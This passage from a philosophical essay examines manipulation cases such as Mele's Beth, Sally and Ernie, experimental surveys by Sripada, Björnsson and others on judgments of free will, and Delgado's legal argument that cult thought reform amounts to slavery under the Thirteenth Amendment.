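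The four cases are easier to apply to slavery if Plum spends twenty years as a contented butler instead of committing a murder. In Case 2, the programmers built him to enjoy the work, and they live in the house he looks after. In Case 4, he grew up in an ordinary family, answered an advertisement and draws a salary. Pereboom would say the two butlers are equally unfree in what they do. But only the first could seriously be called a slave, because only he was made by people for their own use, and they live off his work.

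A compatibilist who takes the hard line will conclude instead that both butlers act freely, and so will Turyn, given his view of Case 2. But the programmers still live off the first butler's work.

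## Ann and Beth: values replaced overnight

Plum's neuroscientists either built him or made him more selfish for one decision. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele instead imagined manipulators who replace a grown woman's settled character with someone else's. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought for years about how she wants to live and has concluded that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants her to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and replace them with Ann's without Beth's knowledge.

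Mele's later retelling, which McKenna (2012) quotes at length in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, describes Beth after the change. Her new zest for work surprises her, and she supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. When she examines her values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, and she embraces it wholeheartedly. She therefore endorses her desires, as Frankfurt requires, and she reasons as well as Ann does. Mele still judges that only Ann is autonomous, or self-governing. In a passage that Talbert (2009) reprints in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, he calls Beth's condition "ersatz self-government" and writes that "external governors lurk" behind the facade.

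If two matching minds can differ in autonomy, the difference must lie outside their present states. Mele finds it in their pasts. Ann developed her values herself, while the dean's team imposed Beth's on her. Philosophers use the term "historical condition" for a requirement about how a person acquired her values.

### Bypassed and stuck

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out the condition Mele proposed in 1995. A person does not hold a value autonomously if two things are true:

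1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to shed it. She cannot bring about the conditions that would let her give it up, and they are not going to arise by themselves.

Neither being unable to give up a value nor having it implanted is enough alone. A devoted father cannot stop caring about his children, but nobody bypassed his judgment to make him care. If the brainwashers had given Beth a liking for marmalade that she could drop whenever she chose, she would still be in charge of what she liked.

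Mele allows two exceptions. Bypassing does not count if the person arranged it herself, as when a smoker hires a hypnotist. It also does not count if she has, or used to have, other values that would support the new one, unless those values are themselves unsheddable and came from bypassing she did not arrange. Suppose a rescuer secretly reverses the dean's work. The new Beth would have objected, and the rescuer has bypassed her judgment as thoroughly as the dean did. Yet on Mele's account the restored values are her own, because they agree with the ones she had before. That seems right about the values, but it does not settle whether the rescuer should have asked her.

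Weimer argues that acquiring a value autonomously is not enough either. He uses Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself dependent on heroin so she can study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and wants to stop, but the craving is too strong. Her desire for heroin is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. Weimer would therefore also require that a person be able to recognise when new evidence calls for giving up a value and to act on that judgment. Luther's inability to recant could be consistent with autonomy, but not if he would have been unable to take in proof that a translator had forged the passages he relied on.

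Weimer's requirement could count against Ann as well as Beth if neither could cut her hours after a doctor's warning. It would also apply to someone who knowingly enters another person's service and later loses the ability to reconsider. A condition about how someone acquired her values would not cover that case.

### Owning a way of deciding

Mele's condition is negative, since it requires only that a person lack a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza require that people respond to reasons, and they add a positive condition. A person must have "taken responsibility" for her way of deliberating, which they call a mechanism, and so made it her own. Mele explains in *Moral Responsibility* (2025) that she does this by coming to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects, and as a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. These beliefs must be based on appropriate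 evidence, and most people acquire them in childhood, when others praise and scold them for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza can say that Beth took responsibility for her old way of weighing work against the rest of life, but not for the one she woke up with.

Mele doubts that the origin of these beliefs matters so much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night a surgeon implants the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Phil did not get that belief from experience, but few people would deny him the credit. His case differs from Beth's because the surgeon did not change the values that move Phil to help.

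Christman looks instead at the person's attitude to her own history. On his original theory, as Weimer reports it, a value is autonomous if she approved, or would have approved, of the process that produced it, and if her approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. Beth fails this test, since she had already resisted the dean's persuasion and would hardly have approved of being brainwashed. Christman later replaced this test with one of non-alienation, on which a value is the person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length in light of an adequate account of how she came to have it.

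If Beth learned what had been done to her, she might be horrified and unable to open a philosophy book without thinking of the dean. But she might also condemn what he did and still be glad of the result, in which case she would count as autonomous under Christman's later test. Weimer objects that her reaction depends on her present mind, which the brainwashers designed, so the test may fail to distinguish her from Ann. A careful manipulator would make Beth grateful as well as zealous. Christman could require that her reflection itself be free of manipulation, but we would then have to examine her past directly, as Mele does.

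The non-alienation test is still useful as evidence. A manipulator who has to keep his methods secret presumably fears that his victim would reject her values if she knew how she got them. If she finds out and keeps her values, we learn less, because she may have come to accept them or the manipulator may have planned for the discovery.

### The view that only the present counts

Frankfurt would hold Beth responsible for what she does, as he would anyone who got a new character from a manipulator. He requires only that a person be wholehearted and that her desires fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind. In his example, someone who is a pig deserves to be treated like one, unless he is a pig against his will.

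Talbert defends a similar conclusion, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a response to the good or ill will that people show one another. Suppose Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann deliberately to hold back Ann's research. Talbert argues that if Ann may not blame Beth, she has to regard the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal. He agrees that the brainwashed soldiers in the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate* are blameless, because their captors produce their movements without involving their values. Beth's values, by contrast, guide her judgments about what to do and so explain her actions.

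He also asks whether Beth could become responsible as time passes. It is hard to believe that she could live for ten years without doing anything that deserved praise or blame. But if she is not responsible on the first morning, it is unclear what could make her responsible later. She already has an adult's understanding, and if she re-examines her values, she will do it with a mind the brainwashers shaped.

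McKenna challenges historical conditions with an imaginary woman. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a childhood. She chooses to work on an article all weekend instead of going to her beloved sister's wedding. In another world, the god creates an ordinary embryo that grows over thirty years into Suzie Normal, who has exactly the same psychology and makes the same choice. If compatibilism is true, Suzie Normal acts freely. It seems arbitrary to deny this of Suzie Instant merely because her psychology formed in a moment instead of over thirty years. But Beth could have the same psychology too, so perhaps she also acts freely when she skips a wedding to work.

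McKenna does not claim to have proved the last step, and there is a good reason to resist it. Suzie Instant had no earlier values to override, so she can meet a negative condition that Beth fails. She cannot meet Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition, because she has had no chance to take responsibility for anything. Mele prefers the negative kind for this reason, though he takes no position on whether instant agents are possible or would be responsible for what they do.

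McKenna also suggests how defenders of Frankfurt could explain why Beth seems less responsible than Ann. Ann may be responsible for more, since she formed her own character as well as acting from it. We may also confuse the wrong the dean did to Beth with an excuse for what she does next. These suggestions are plausible, and they let us say both that Beth deserves blame for injuring Ann and that the dean robbed Beth of a life she had chosen.

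### One bad day

Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* includes a more violent story, "One Bad Day". Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* singles it out as a prominent case. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. When he was young, Chuck felt some guilt about torturing animals, and he deliberately trained himself out of it. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge Chuck responsible for his murders but not Sally for hers.

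Talbert had already questioned an earlier version of the contrast. Young Chuck set out to become a remorseless killer because that life already appealed to him, and he did not choose to find it appealing. If people must be responsible for their values, he argues, there is no principled place to stop looking further back. This is a serious problem for a theory that requires people to have made themselves, but less serious for one concerned only with whether somebody overrode a character the person already had.

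Mele's recent condition is of that kind. He holds that a person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years before the manipulation, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
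4. Because of the change, she either cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only on the strength of other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

Sally fits this description. Beth may not, because a woman who merely preferred a varied life could presumably have wanted to work through an occasional weekend. The words "very recent" also leave open Talbert's question about the tenth year. Mele claims only that his condition is sufficient for lacking responsibility. But these limits matter when the condition is used to understand servitude, because a servant's values may change by small steps and he may serve for decades.

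Mele's condition does not cover young children, who are not yet responsible for their values. McKenna's 2021 article *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* proposes a historical requirement for developed adults and a nonhistorical account of young children, because it is "just dumb luck" what values small children start with. Mele answers with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey if manipulators gave him a nasty child's values overnight and he was cruel to a playmate in the morning. Mickey had learned a little from the consequences of his behaviour, and he would probably have been kind without the manipulators. Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees with Mele that history matters but argues for a positive condition.

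### Diana and Ernie

Mele had published a case in 2006 that is harder for historical theories to handle. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She deduces from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes the zygote, places it in Mary, and does not intervene again. The child, Ernie, grows up like anyone else, becomes thoughtful and self-controlled, and at thirty decides after careful deliberation to do what Diana planned.

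The zygote argument follows the same pattern as Pereboom's. If Ernie does not act freely or responsibly, and nothing relevant distinguishes him from other people in a deterministic universe, then they do not either.

Historical conditions do not help compatibilists with Ernie's case. Beth had values for the brainwashers to erase, and even Mickey had a few, but Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass, as De Marco and Cyr point out. Ernie could also satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's positive condition, because he learned in the normal way that his choices affect people and that they will hold him to account. A compatibilist who explained Beth's lack of freedom by her history must either find another reason why Ernie is not free or accept that he acts freely. McKenna and Mele agree that compatibilists are committed to accepting that he does.

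Fischer accepts it readily. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he replaces the goddess with ordinary parents who have specific intentions for their child's future when they conceive him. He thinks those intentions are irrelevant to whether the son is responsible for what he does thirty years later. Mickelson argues that the original zygote argument is invalid, because even if Ernie lacks free will, determinism need not be the reason. Ernie may lack it because he did not create himself in the way free will requires. People in an undetermined universe could have the same bad luck in how they came to be constituted.

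Garnett thinks Ernie may well be responsible for what he does, but is less free than other people because he is subject to Diana's will. Determinism increases this subjection because it lets her plan the outcome in full detail and be certain of it. Garnett can therefore explain why the case is disturbing without concluding that determinism takes away everyone's freedom, since nobody has planned an ordinary deterministic life.

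### What the dean still controls

Beth now works 84 hours a week because her dean decided she should. If Mele is right, the values that motivate her to work this much are not her own, but it does not follow that the dean owns her.

Suppose the dean dismisses the brainwashers after one night and can't get them back. He has made Beth love philosophy, but not his university, so if a rival department offers her a better library, she will move. Until then she draws a salary, picks her own topics and can sue him if she finds out what he did. He profits from her articles, as any employer profits from a hard worker, but he can't tell her what to write next. On Garnett's account she is still subject to his will to some extent, because she does what he got her to do. But his intention was not very specific. Although he terribly wronged her and chose the life she now runs, he left most of it for her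 to arrange.

For that one night, the dean treated Beth as an owner treats a thing, by altering her to suit his purposes. The judges in the Foča case set no minimum period for slavery, so a prosecutor could argue that he enslaved her until morning. The argument would be weak if nothing afterwards depended on him, because the judges also considered the quality of the relationship, and the two may have little relationship after that night.

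Now suppose the dean keeps the brainwashers on retainer. He reads Beth's list of publications every spring and orders another session if she has slowed down or has been looking at job advertisements. Her days feel exactly as they did in the first version, and Mele's condition has the same result for her values. But she now has external governors. The dean uses her labour, stops her from leaving and corrects her whenever she begins to recover a will of her own. She is in much the same position as the hypnotist's servant, and the case for calling her a slave is about as strong.

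The brainwashers could have given the dean continuing control over Beth in a single night by making her want whatever he wants. He would never need them again, because his wishes would decide what she did each day. He might mention on Monday that he would like a book written, on Tuesday that his lawn was getting long, and on Wednesday that he was short of money. If he then died, her devotion might last for years, but she would have no master unless somebody else learned how to use it.

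Diana's kind of control falls between these cases. She wanted one event from Ernie and did not otherwise use him, so he is hardly her slave. But she could have designed him to tend her temple garden contentedly until he died, and she could have lived on what he grew. Unlike an ordinary master, she could not change her orders without intervening again, though with her foresight she would seldom need to. If she took the harvest every autumn, it would be odd to say that she had only wronged Ernie before he was born.

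As long as the dean can have any of his staff brainwashed without fear of discovery, he dominates Ann too, although her values are her own. If he loses that power, both women are free of him, even though Beth's values came from the brainwashers.

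## Bill and Dr Z: what ordinary people judge

Philosophers who write about Plum, Beth and Ernie mostly expect readers to feel that a manipulated person does not act freely, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists think readers are reacting to the outside source of the person's aims, while many compatibilists think readers suspect that the person's mind is damaged. Sripada doubted that philosophers could settle this by examining their own reactions, because two readers may imagine the same story differently, and people are bad at telling which feature of a story they are reacting to. So he tested a story on 360 people recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks.

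### The orphan and the plan

In the story, Bill sees a woman called Mrs White jogging in the park. He hates her, thinks clearly about his desires and values, and decides to kill her. Afterwards he wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Dr Z, a scientist and expert at indoctrination, also hates Mrs White. He has planned to take a baby from an orphanage and raise him to kill her, by rewarding the right behaviour and scripting the major events of his life. He has already tried this on five other children, and each grew up to kill the person Dr Z had chosen.

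In the first study, half of the 240 participants read that Dr Z carried out his plan on Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs White entirely by chance. Among those who read the second version, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent of those who read that Dr Z had raised him.

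The participants were more willing to hold Bill responsible than to say that he acted of his own free will. Even when Dr Z had raised him, on average they leaned towards agreeing that he was morally responsible. This fits Fischer's suggestion that someone can be responsible for what he does without being autonomous.

### What people believed about Bill's mind

Sripada also asked about two kinds of damage Dr Z might have done. Three statements concerned Bill's information, such as that he acted on false information about Mrs White and had no chance to learn the truth. Three others concerned his "deep self", such as that the killing did not reflect the kind of person he truly was. Sripada uses the term for a person's real values, as opposed to attitudes that someone has laid over them. When Dr Z had raised Bill, an average of 63 per cent agreed with the statements about information and 38 per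 cent with those about his deep self. People who agreed with such statements also tended to deny that Bill acted of his own free will.

Sripada used mediation analysis to test whether these beliefs explained the gap between the two groups. This method estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose a hospital gives coffee to half its night staff, who then make fewer mistakes than the rest. If staff who report being equally alert make the same number of mistakes with or without coffee, the coffee probably works by making people alert. In Sripada's study, Dr Z's involvement corresponds to the coffee, beliefs about Bill's mind to alertness, and judgments about his freedom to the mistakes.

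The beliefs about Bill's mind accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of Dr Z's involvement. Once Sripada controlled for these beliefs, whether Dr Z had raised Bill had no statistically significant effect. People may therefore call a manipulated man unfree because they imagine him as ignorant or at odds with himself, rather than because someone else chose his aims.

In the second study, Sripada gave 120 new participants the version in which Dr Z raises Bill, with a paragraph added at the end in which Bill had learned about right and wrong and about different ways to live, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent agreed that he killed her of his own free will. The share who agreed he was misinformed fell to 30 per cent, but the share who agreed he was acting against his deep self fell only slightly, to 32 per cent. Sripada found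 that beliefs about the deep self accounted for about 90 per cent of the remaining difference between this Bill and the one whom Dr Z never met.

These results support both compatibilist replies to manipulation cases. People who think Dr Z damaged Bill's mind tend to call Bill unfree, as the soft-line reply predicts. Those who think Bill's mind is sound tend to call him free, which is the correct judgment according to the hard-line reply. If this explanation is right, how people judge the hypnotist's servant would depend on whether they suspect that he still wants to leave, beneath the planted wishes.

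### Questions that mentioned Dr Z

Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self also mentioned Dr Z. One was that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and the other was that Dr Z constrained him to act against what he wanted deep down. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, objects that people could agree with these because they thought the murder was Dr Z's doing, which is closer to the incompatibilist explanation. Both statements are also false in the version where Dr Z never meets Bill, so the two groups were bound to answer them differently whatever they thought of Bill's mind.

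Björnsson repeated the first study without these references to Dr Z. He recruited 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. This time, 43 per cent of the effect on judgments of freedom and responsibility did not pass through beliefs about Bill's information or deep self.

He also questioned the order of cause and effect. In the hospital, a nurse might report feeling alert because she notices that she is making few mistakes. Similarly, people might first decide that Bill was not responsible and then conclude that the killing did not reflect who he really was. Björnsson compared statistical models that put the causes in different orders. His data fitted much better with models in which beliefs about the deep self came after judgments of freedom and responsibility. When he reanalysed Sripada's published figures, the best model had Sripada's order but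 also a direct effect of manipulation, which Sripada had not found. Sripada's conclusion therefore seems to depend heavily on how he worded his questions.

Björnsson also asked people whether they agreed that the killing was "ultimately explained by factors outside his control". In his two main models, agreement with this statement accounted for 49 and 78 per cent of the effect of manipulation on judgments of moral responsibility. He takes this as some support for incompatibilism. But the obvious factor outside Bill's control was Dr Z, so people may have agreed because Bill's character had outside causes or because another man had designed it. Björnsson accepts that compatibilists could appeal to deliberate interference by another person, or to Mele's idea that manipulation bypasses a person's capacities.

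Björnsson also reports other objections from Gorin's *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013). The story leaves open whether Bill's upbringing guaranteed the murder, so people who call him free may assume that he could have turned out differently. The story also differs from Pereboom's first case, where the neuroscientists supply all of Plum's values and leave him no deeper self to act against.

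### Changing only the manipulator's intention

To test whether another person's intention matters, Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, varied that intention and kept the victim's situation the same. They used a story about a government that destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a neighbouring village has food, and they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers are equally hungry in both versions and know nothing of any plan.

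The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had intended the attack. The average rating fell from 5.32 to 4.35, with higher numbers meaning more blame. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack, but in one version the workers raided a different village from the one the government intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27 versus 3.89).

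Phillips and Shaw considered whether people were simply moving blame from the workers to the government. Across four stories, the belief that the manipulator had "made" the others act explained the result, but beliefs about how badly he had behaved did not. In a final study of 300 people, participants thought the hardship put equal pressure on the workers whether or not anyone had planned it. People seem to treat a planned hardship as a kind of control, even when it feels the same as an unplanned one to those who suffer it. The mediation analysis behind this explanation is open to the same doubt about cause and effect as Sripada's, but the experiments show directly that changing the intention changes the blame.

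Phillips and Shaw asked about blame, not free will. The government also changes the workers' circumstances but not their values, so it is closer to the mugger than to the hypnotist.

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) compared the two kinds of influence in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of its six stories, a man called Cedric is eating breakfast at an outdoor bistro when something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee. A businessman at the next table jumps up and knocks the table over, and Cedric falls and dies. In some versions, a pigeon drops a nut into the cup, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. In others, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops in a pill that makes the businessman want to kill.

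The researchers added features of manipulation one at a time. The businessman's rated responsibility did not change significantly with whether a person or an animal started the chain of events, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether he foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other features lowered it. The table uses the Manhattan story as the example, but the ratings are averages across all six stories, for versions in which the businessman means to kill. They combine judgments of free will, blame, causation and moral responsibility on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

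| Feature added to the tourist's behaviour | Businessman's rating without it | Businessman's rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| He intends to make the businessman jump up | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| He also intends Cedric's death | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| He uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The drug made by far the largest difference and was the only thing that brought the average below the midpoint. It lowered the rating for free will by itself from 5.2 to 2.8. Murray and Lombrozo count the drug as bypassing the victim's mind. They conclude that manipulation arguments fail as appeals to ordinary opinion, since people call the victim unfree only when someone bypasses his mind, and determinism does not bypass anyone's mind.

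They also suspect that the smaller effects of intention have little to do with control. In two of the experiments that varied intentions, the businessman's wish to kill lowered the tourist's responsibility too, although that wish could not have influenced the tourist beforehand. People may simply hold each person less responsible when two people intend the same thing. Only the drug affected the businessman's responsibility ratings significantly more than his intentions affected the tourist's.

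Nobody drops the drug by accident in the Manhattan story, however, so the experiments leave open whether people excuse the businessman only because of what the drug does to his mind or partly because the tourist chose to use it. In a 2013 study summarised by Murray and Lombrozo, Feltz found that people excused someone significantly less when a brain tumour influenced him than when another person manipulated him, which suggests that the choice matters. Many ordinary people apparently don't share Pereboom's view that Plum would be no more to blame if a machine formed by chance had manipulated him.

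### Manipulated alone or with everyone else

Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, tested whether people consider someone's history when judging responsibility. In three experiments, a substantial number of participants denied that people who had been manipulated in the past were responsible. In one comparison, 58 per cent denied that a woman called Sally was responsible when she had been manipulated, against about 3 per cent when she had not. Taylor and Maranges attribute the effect to a belief that manipulation had reduced the person's free will, and reject the explanation that participants thought she had become someone else. The results favour Mele's view that the past matters over Frankfurt's view that only the present does, at least as an account of what many people believe.

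People may react differently to Mele's case of Ernie, whom a goddess designs before birth. Sripada predicted that people would not call such a person unfree, because he has no earlier values for the designer to overwrite. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, likewise concludes that ordinary people's reactions to these cases do not support the zygote argument.

People's judgments also depend on how many others share the victim's situation. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* presents experiments based on Pereboom's cases in which participants judged someone less free if he was the only manipulated person in his universe than if everyone was manipulated. They also judged him less free if he alone was determined than if everyone was. Perhaps people call someone unfree partly because he has less control over his life than those around him. They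 might therefore judge a member of Walden Two more free than the hypnotist's servant, whose neighbours have wishes that nobody planted. But comparing someone's control with that of others is a poor guide to slavery, since a slave on a plantation is no less a slave because everyone who works beside him is one too.

### What the surveys leave open

Participants in these experiments judged whether the manipulated person was free in doing one thing, usually a killing, or responsible for it. They were not asked whether he was a slave, or even whether he was a free person. People who are shocked by a murder may want to hold someone responsible for it, a wish they would not have when reading about a contented servant.

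A more relevant experiment would describe Dr Z raising Bill to love looking after Dr Z's house, and then living off Bill's work. One group would judge whether Bill cleans the house of his own free will, and another would judge whether he is Dr Z's slave. If most people in each group answered yes, that would suggest they do not think of slavery as service against one's will. A second version, in which Dr Z dies and Bill keeps the house for himself, would test whether people think Bill needs a living master to be a slave.

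Even a clear result would be weak evidence about what slavery is. The participants in these studies read short stories online and rated sentences that they may have understood in different ways. Sam Murray reported in a May 2025 comment on the Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that people tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. Answers about manipulation could be more stable, but Sripada's results changed when Björnsson reworded a few statements, which is a reason to doubt it.

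Sripada still has good reason to study these reactions, because Pereboom and Kane appeal to them to argue against compatibilism. If people are reacting to the damage to Bill's mind, that appeal is much weaker. Whether Dr Z owns Bill is a different question. It depends on what Dr Z can do with Bill and what he does, and people in slave-owning societies have often been wrong about what one person may do with another.

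## Cult recruits: the argument that thought reform is slavery

In the 1970s many parents believed that someone like the imaginary Dr Z had taken control of their grown children. Young people in America and Europe were joining new religions such as the Unification Church, whose followers regarded its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) describes in *The Unification Church* how well-educated converts gave up promising careers to raise money in the street, and married partners they had met only hours before. Their parents could think of no explanation except brainwashing. Public fear grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died, most of them from cyanide, at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana.

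In *Religious Totalism as Slavery* (1980–81), the legal scholar Richard Delgado argued that some of these groups were holding slaves. He applied the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, to isolated religious communities whose leaders use intensive psychological methods, often called thought reform, to control how members think. According to Delgado, recruits give up their possessions, work twelve to fourteen hours a day and hand over everything they earn. Their leaders decide where they live, how long they sleep and whom they marry. After some months, the recruits work among ordinary people and could walk away, but their training has left them with no desire to. If this description is accurate, these recruits are close to real versions of the hypnotist's servant.

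### A ban without exceptions

Earlier critics of these groups had argued that thought reform harms recruits and that recruits do not really consent to it. A court that accepts this must still weigh the harm against the group's freedom of religion, and the result is hard to predict. Delgado first points out that the ban on slavery is categorical, so no religious purpose can excuse a practice if it is slavery.

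His second step is to argue that only the resulting condition matters. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the leaders used drugs, threats or locked gates, or that the members were ill or insane. Delgado thought manipulators might one day control people's minds without such methods, and he wanted a law that would still apply.

Third, Delgado argues that a person can praise his condition and still be a slave. On this view, a cult member can be a slave even if he believes, and tells anyone who asks, that his soul depends on serving his leader.

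The first step supports the argument less than it seems to. The ban has no exceptions partly because judges leave the difficult cases out of the definition. Courts have decided that the military draft, sailors' contracts and six days of compulsory road work a year are not slavery or involuntary servitude. A judge considering a religious commune would still have to decide whether life there was more like plantation slavery or a sailor's service under contract.

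Delgado also argues that converts' consent is defective because they never have both the knowledge and the capacity to decide at the same time. Suppose a student accepts a dinner invitation from friendly strangers who do not mention a church. She is capable of deciding whether to join one, but does not know that they are recruiting her. Weeks later, at a camp in the country, they tell her who they are and what they expect. By then, Delgado argues, isolation, chanting, guilt, poor food and lack of sleep have left her unable to judge what she hears.

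There is some evidence for the first half of this argument. The Spectator (1984) reported that 18 per cent of American members of the Unification Church had not realised which church they were joining until after they had joined. The second half is more contentious. In *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, published in the same issue as Delgado's article, Robbins objects that the claim amounts to calling converts mentally incompetent without giving them the hearing that the law normally requires.

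Under Delgado's approach, a court could ignore the question of consent, which he considers an advantage. But the court would then have to treat a woman who joined with full knowledge and a clear head the same as the tired student if they ended up living the same life.

### The purposes of the ban

Delgado admitted that "the fit is not perfect" between cult life and the slavery cases that courts had already decided. He therefore asked what the Thirteenth Amendment is for, and named four aims:

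1. to prevent the degradation of people whom others treat as property;
2. to prevent the misery of slaves;
3. to prevent the corruption of masters by their power over other people;
4. to prevent the social stagnation that slavery causes.

Delgado thought cults go against all four aims. Ordinary members live in crowded, unhealthy houses while some leaders own yachts, Jim Jones's career shows what unlimited power does to a leader, and closed groups shut out new ideas. But the last three aims are a poor guide to who is a slave. Hermits endure hardship, politicians become corrupt, and plenty of harmless sects avoid the modern world. The hypnotist's servant is not even miserable. His position is wrong for a reason much closer to the first aim, which Delgado also considered the strongest reason to intervene.

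Delgado cited the Jonestown residents who followed their leader to their deaths as evidence of how malleable people are. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, cautions that nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen, that adults squirted the poison down the babies' throats, and that several people died of gunshot wounds while trying to escape into the jungle. Some residents may have died willingly, but Jones also relied on force.

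### Dora Jones

Delgado's most useful precedent was *United States v. Ingalls*, a case about Dora Jones, a domestic servant in California. The judge, Weinberger (1947), describes how Jones came to work for Elizabeth Ingalls at seventeen and served her for more than 25 years without pay or a day off. Decades earlier, Jones had had an affair with Ingalls's first husband and an abortion. Whenever she spoke of leaving, Ingalls threatened to have her imprisoned for it. Ingalls also told her that she was not bright enough to manage alone and would end up in a mental institution if not in prison.

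In October 1946, on a trip across the country, Ingalls's daughter persuaded Jones to leave the family car. At the police station in Berkeley, Ingalls repeated her threats in front of an officer, and Jones went back with her. For about the next month, Ingalls stayed in an exclusive hotel while Jones slept in the car outside. A jury convicted Ingalls of enticing Jones to travel with intent to hold her as a slave, and the judge denied a new trial.

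Weinberger had told the jury that a slave is someone "wholly subject to the will of another", who has no freedom of action and is in a state of "enforced compulsory service". Delgado quotes a version that leaves out the compulsory service. He also quotes the words "one who has lost the power of resistance" as part of the court's definition, but in the judgment they come from a dictionary's secondary meaning of "slave", followed by the examples of slaves to passion, lust, drink and ambition.

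The omission matters because the hypnotist's servant is subject to another's will, but it is doubtful that anyone compels him to serve. Dora Jones served because she was afraid. Her case shows that a person can be a slave without being locked up, and even if she walks back to her owner from a police station, but it does not show that a willing servant can be a slave.

The other cases that Delgado cites have the same limitation. In *United States v. Bibbs*, an appeal court upheld the convictions of Florida farm owners and labour contractors who had made their field hands too afraid of the consequences to take their chances to escape. In 1979, prosecutors charged three members of the Church of God and True Holiness with holding churchgoers in slavery. They alleged religious and psychological pressure, but also beatings and whippings. Delgado acknowledged that no court had yet considered whether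 supernatural fears could be enough. The Supreme Court later ruled that a conviction for involuntary servitude requires physical or legal force or the threat of it (Wrosch, 1992, *Undue Influence, Involuntary Servitude and Brainwashing*). Under that rule, a preacher's warnings of hell would not be enough, although Ingalls's threats of prison probably would be.

### Monks and soldiers

If slavery depends only on a person's resulting condition, it is hard to see why some monks and army recruits are not slaves too. A monk who has taken a vow of obedience may own nothing, rise in the night to pray, work without wages and live wherever his abbot sends him. A recruit in basic training has even less say over his day, and the army sets out to change how he thinks.

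Delgado has a partial answer in his footnotes. He writes that the law treats work as servitude only if the worker does it mainly for the master's benefit. Cult leaders would say that their followers work for God, but he observes that the leaders are nearly always very rich. Wrosch makes a similar distinction, describing a kind of long-term persuasion in which a stronger person claims to care about a more vulnerable one but exploits and harms them. She thinks that Alcoholics Anonymous benefits the drinker, even though it may overcome their will to drink. She also thinks that a disciplined army is useful enough to outweigh what each soldier loses.

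Exploitation is a sensible test, and the Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines also require it. It lets a court examine bank accounts instead of doctrines. But Delgado might not welcome two of its consequences. A leader who controlled his followers completely, but took nothing from them and lived as poorly as they did, would not count as a slaveholder. And a wealthy, long-established religious order could look worse than a poor new one.

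Courts could protect established religions by relying on the rule that the Thirteenth Amendment does not cover kinds of service that society has traditionally accepted. New religions lack such a tradition, so the law would tolerate strict obedience in an old church and punish it in a new one, even though religious freedom is supposed to prevent such unequal treatment.

Robbins makes the broader objection that "mind control" lumps together very different accusations. Some, such as fraud and false imprisonment, are already illegal and a court can investigate them, while others, such as the claim that chanting destroys free will, are much harder to test. He fears that a vague charge combining the two would let officials punish people for holding strange beliefs. He quotes a New York judge who, in a prosecution of Hare Krishna leaders, called the theory that rituals and teaching could amount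 to imprisonment "fraught with danger". A federal court had no doubt that a church that actually held people in servitude could not use religious freedom as a defense, but the question is harder when the only alleged means of enslavement is the religion itself.

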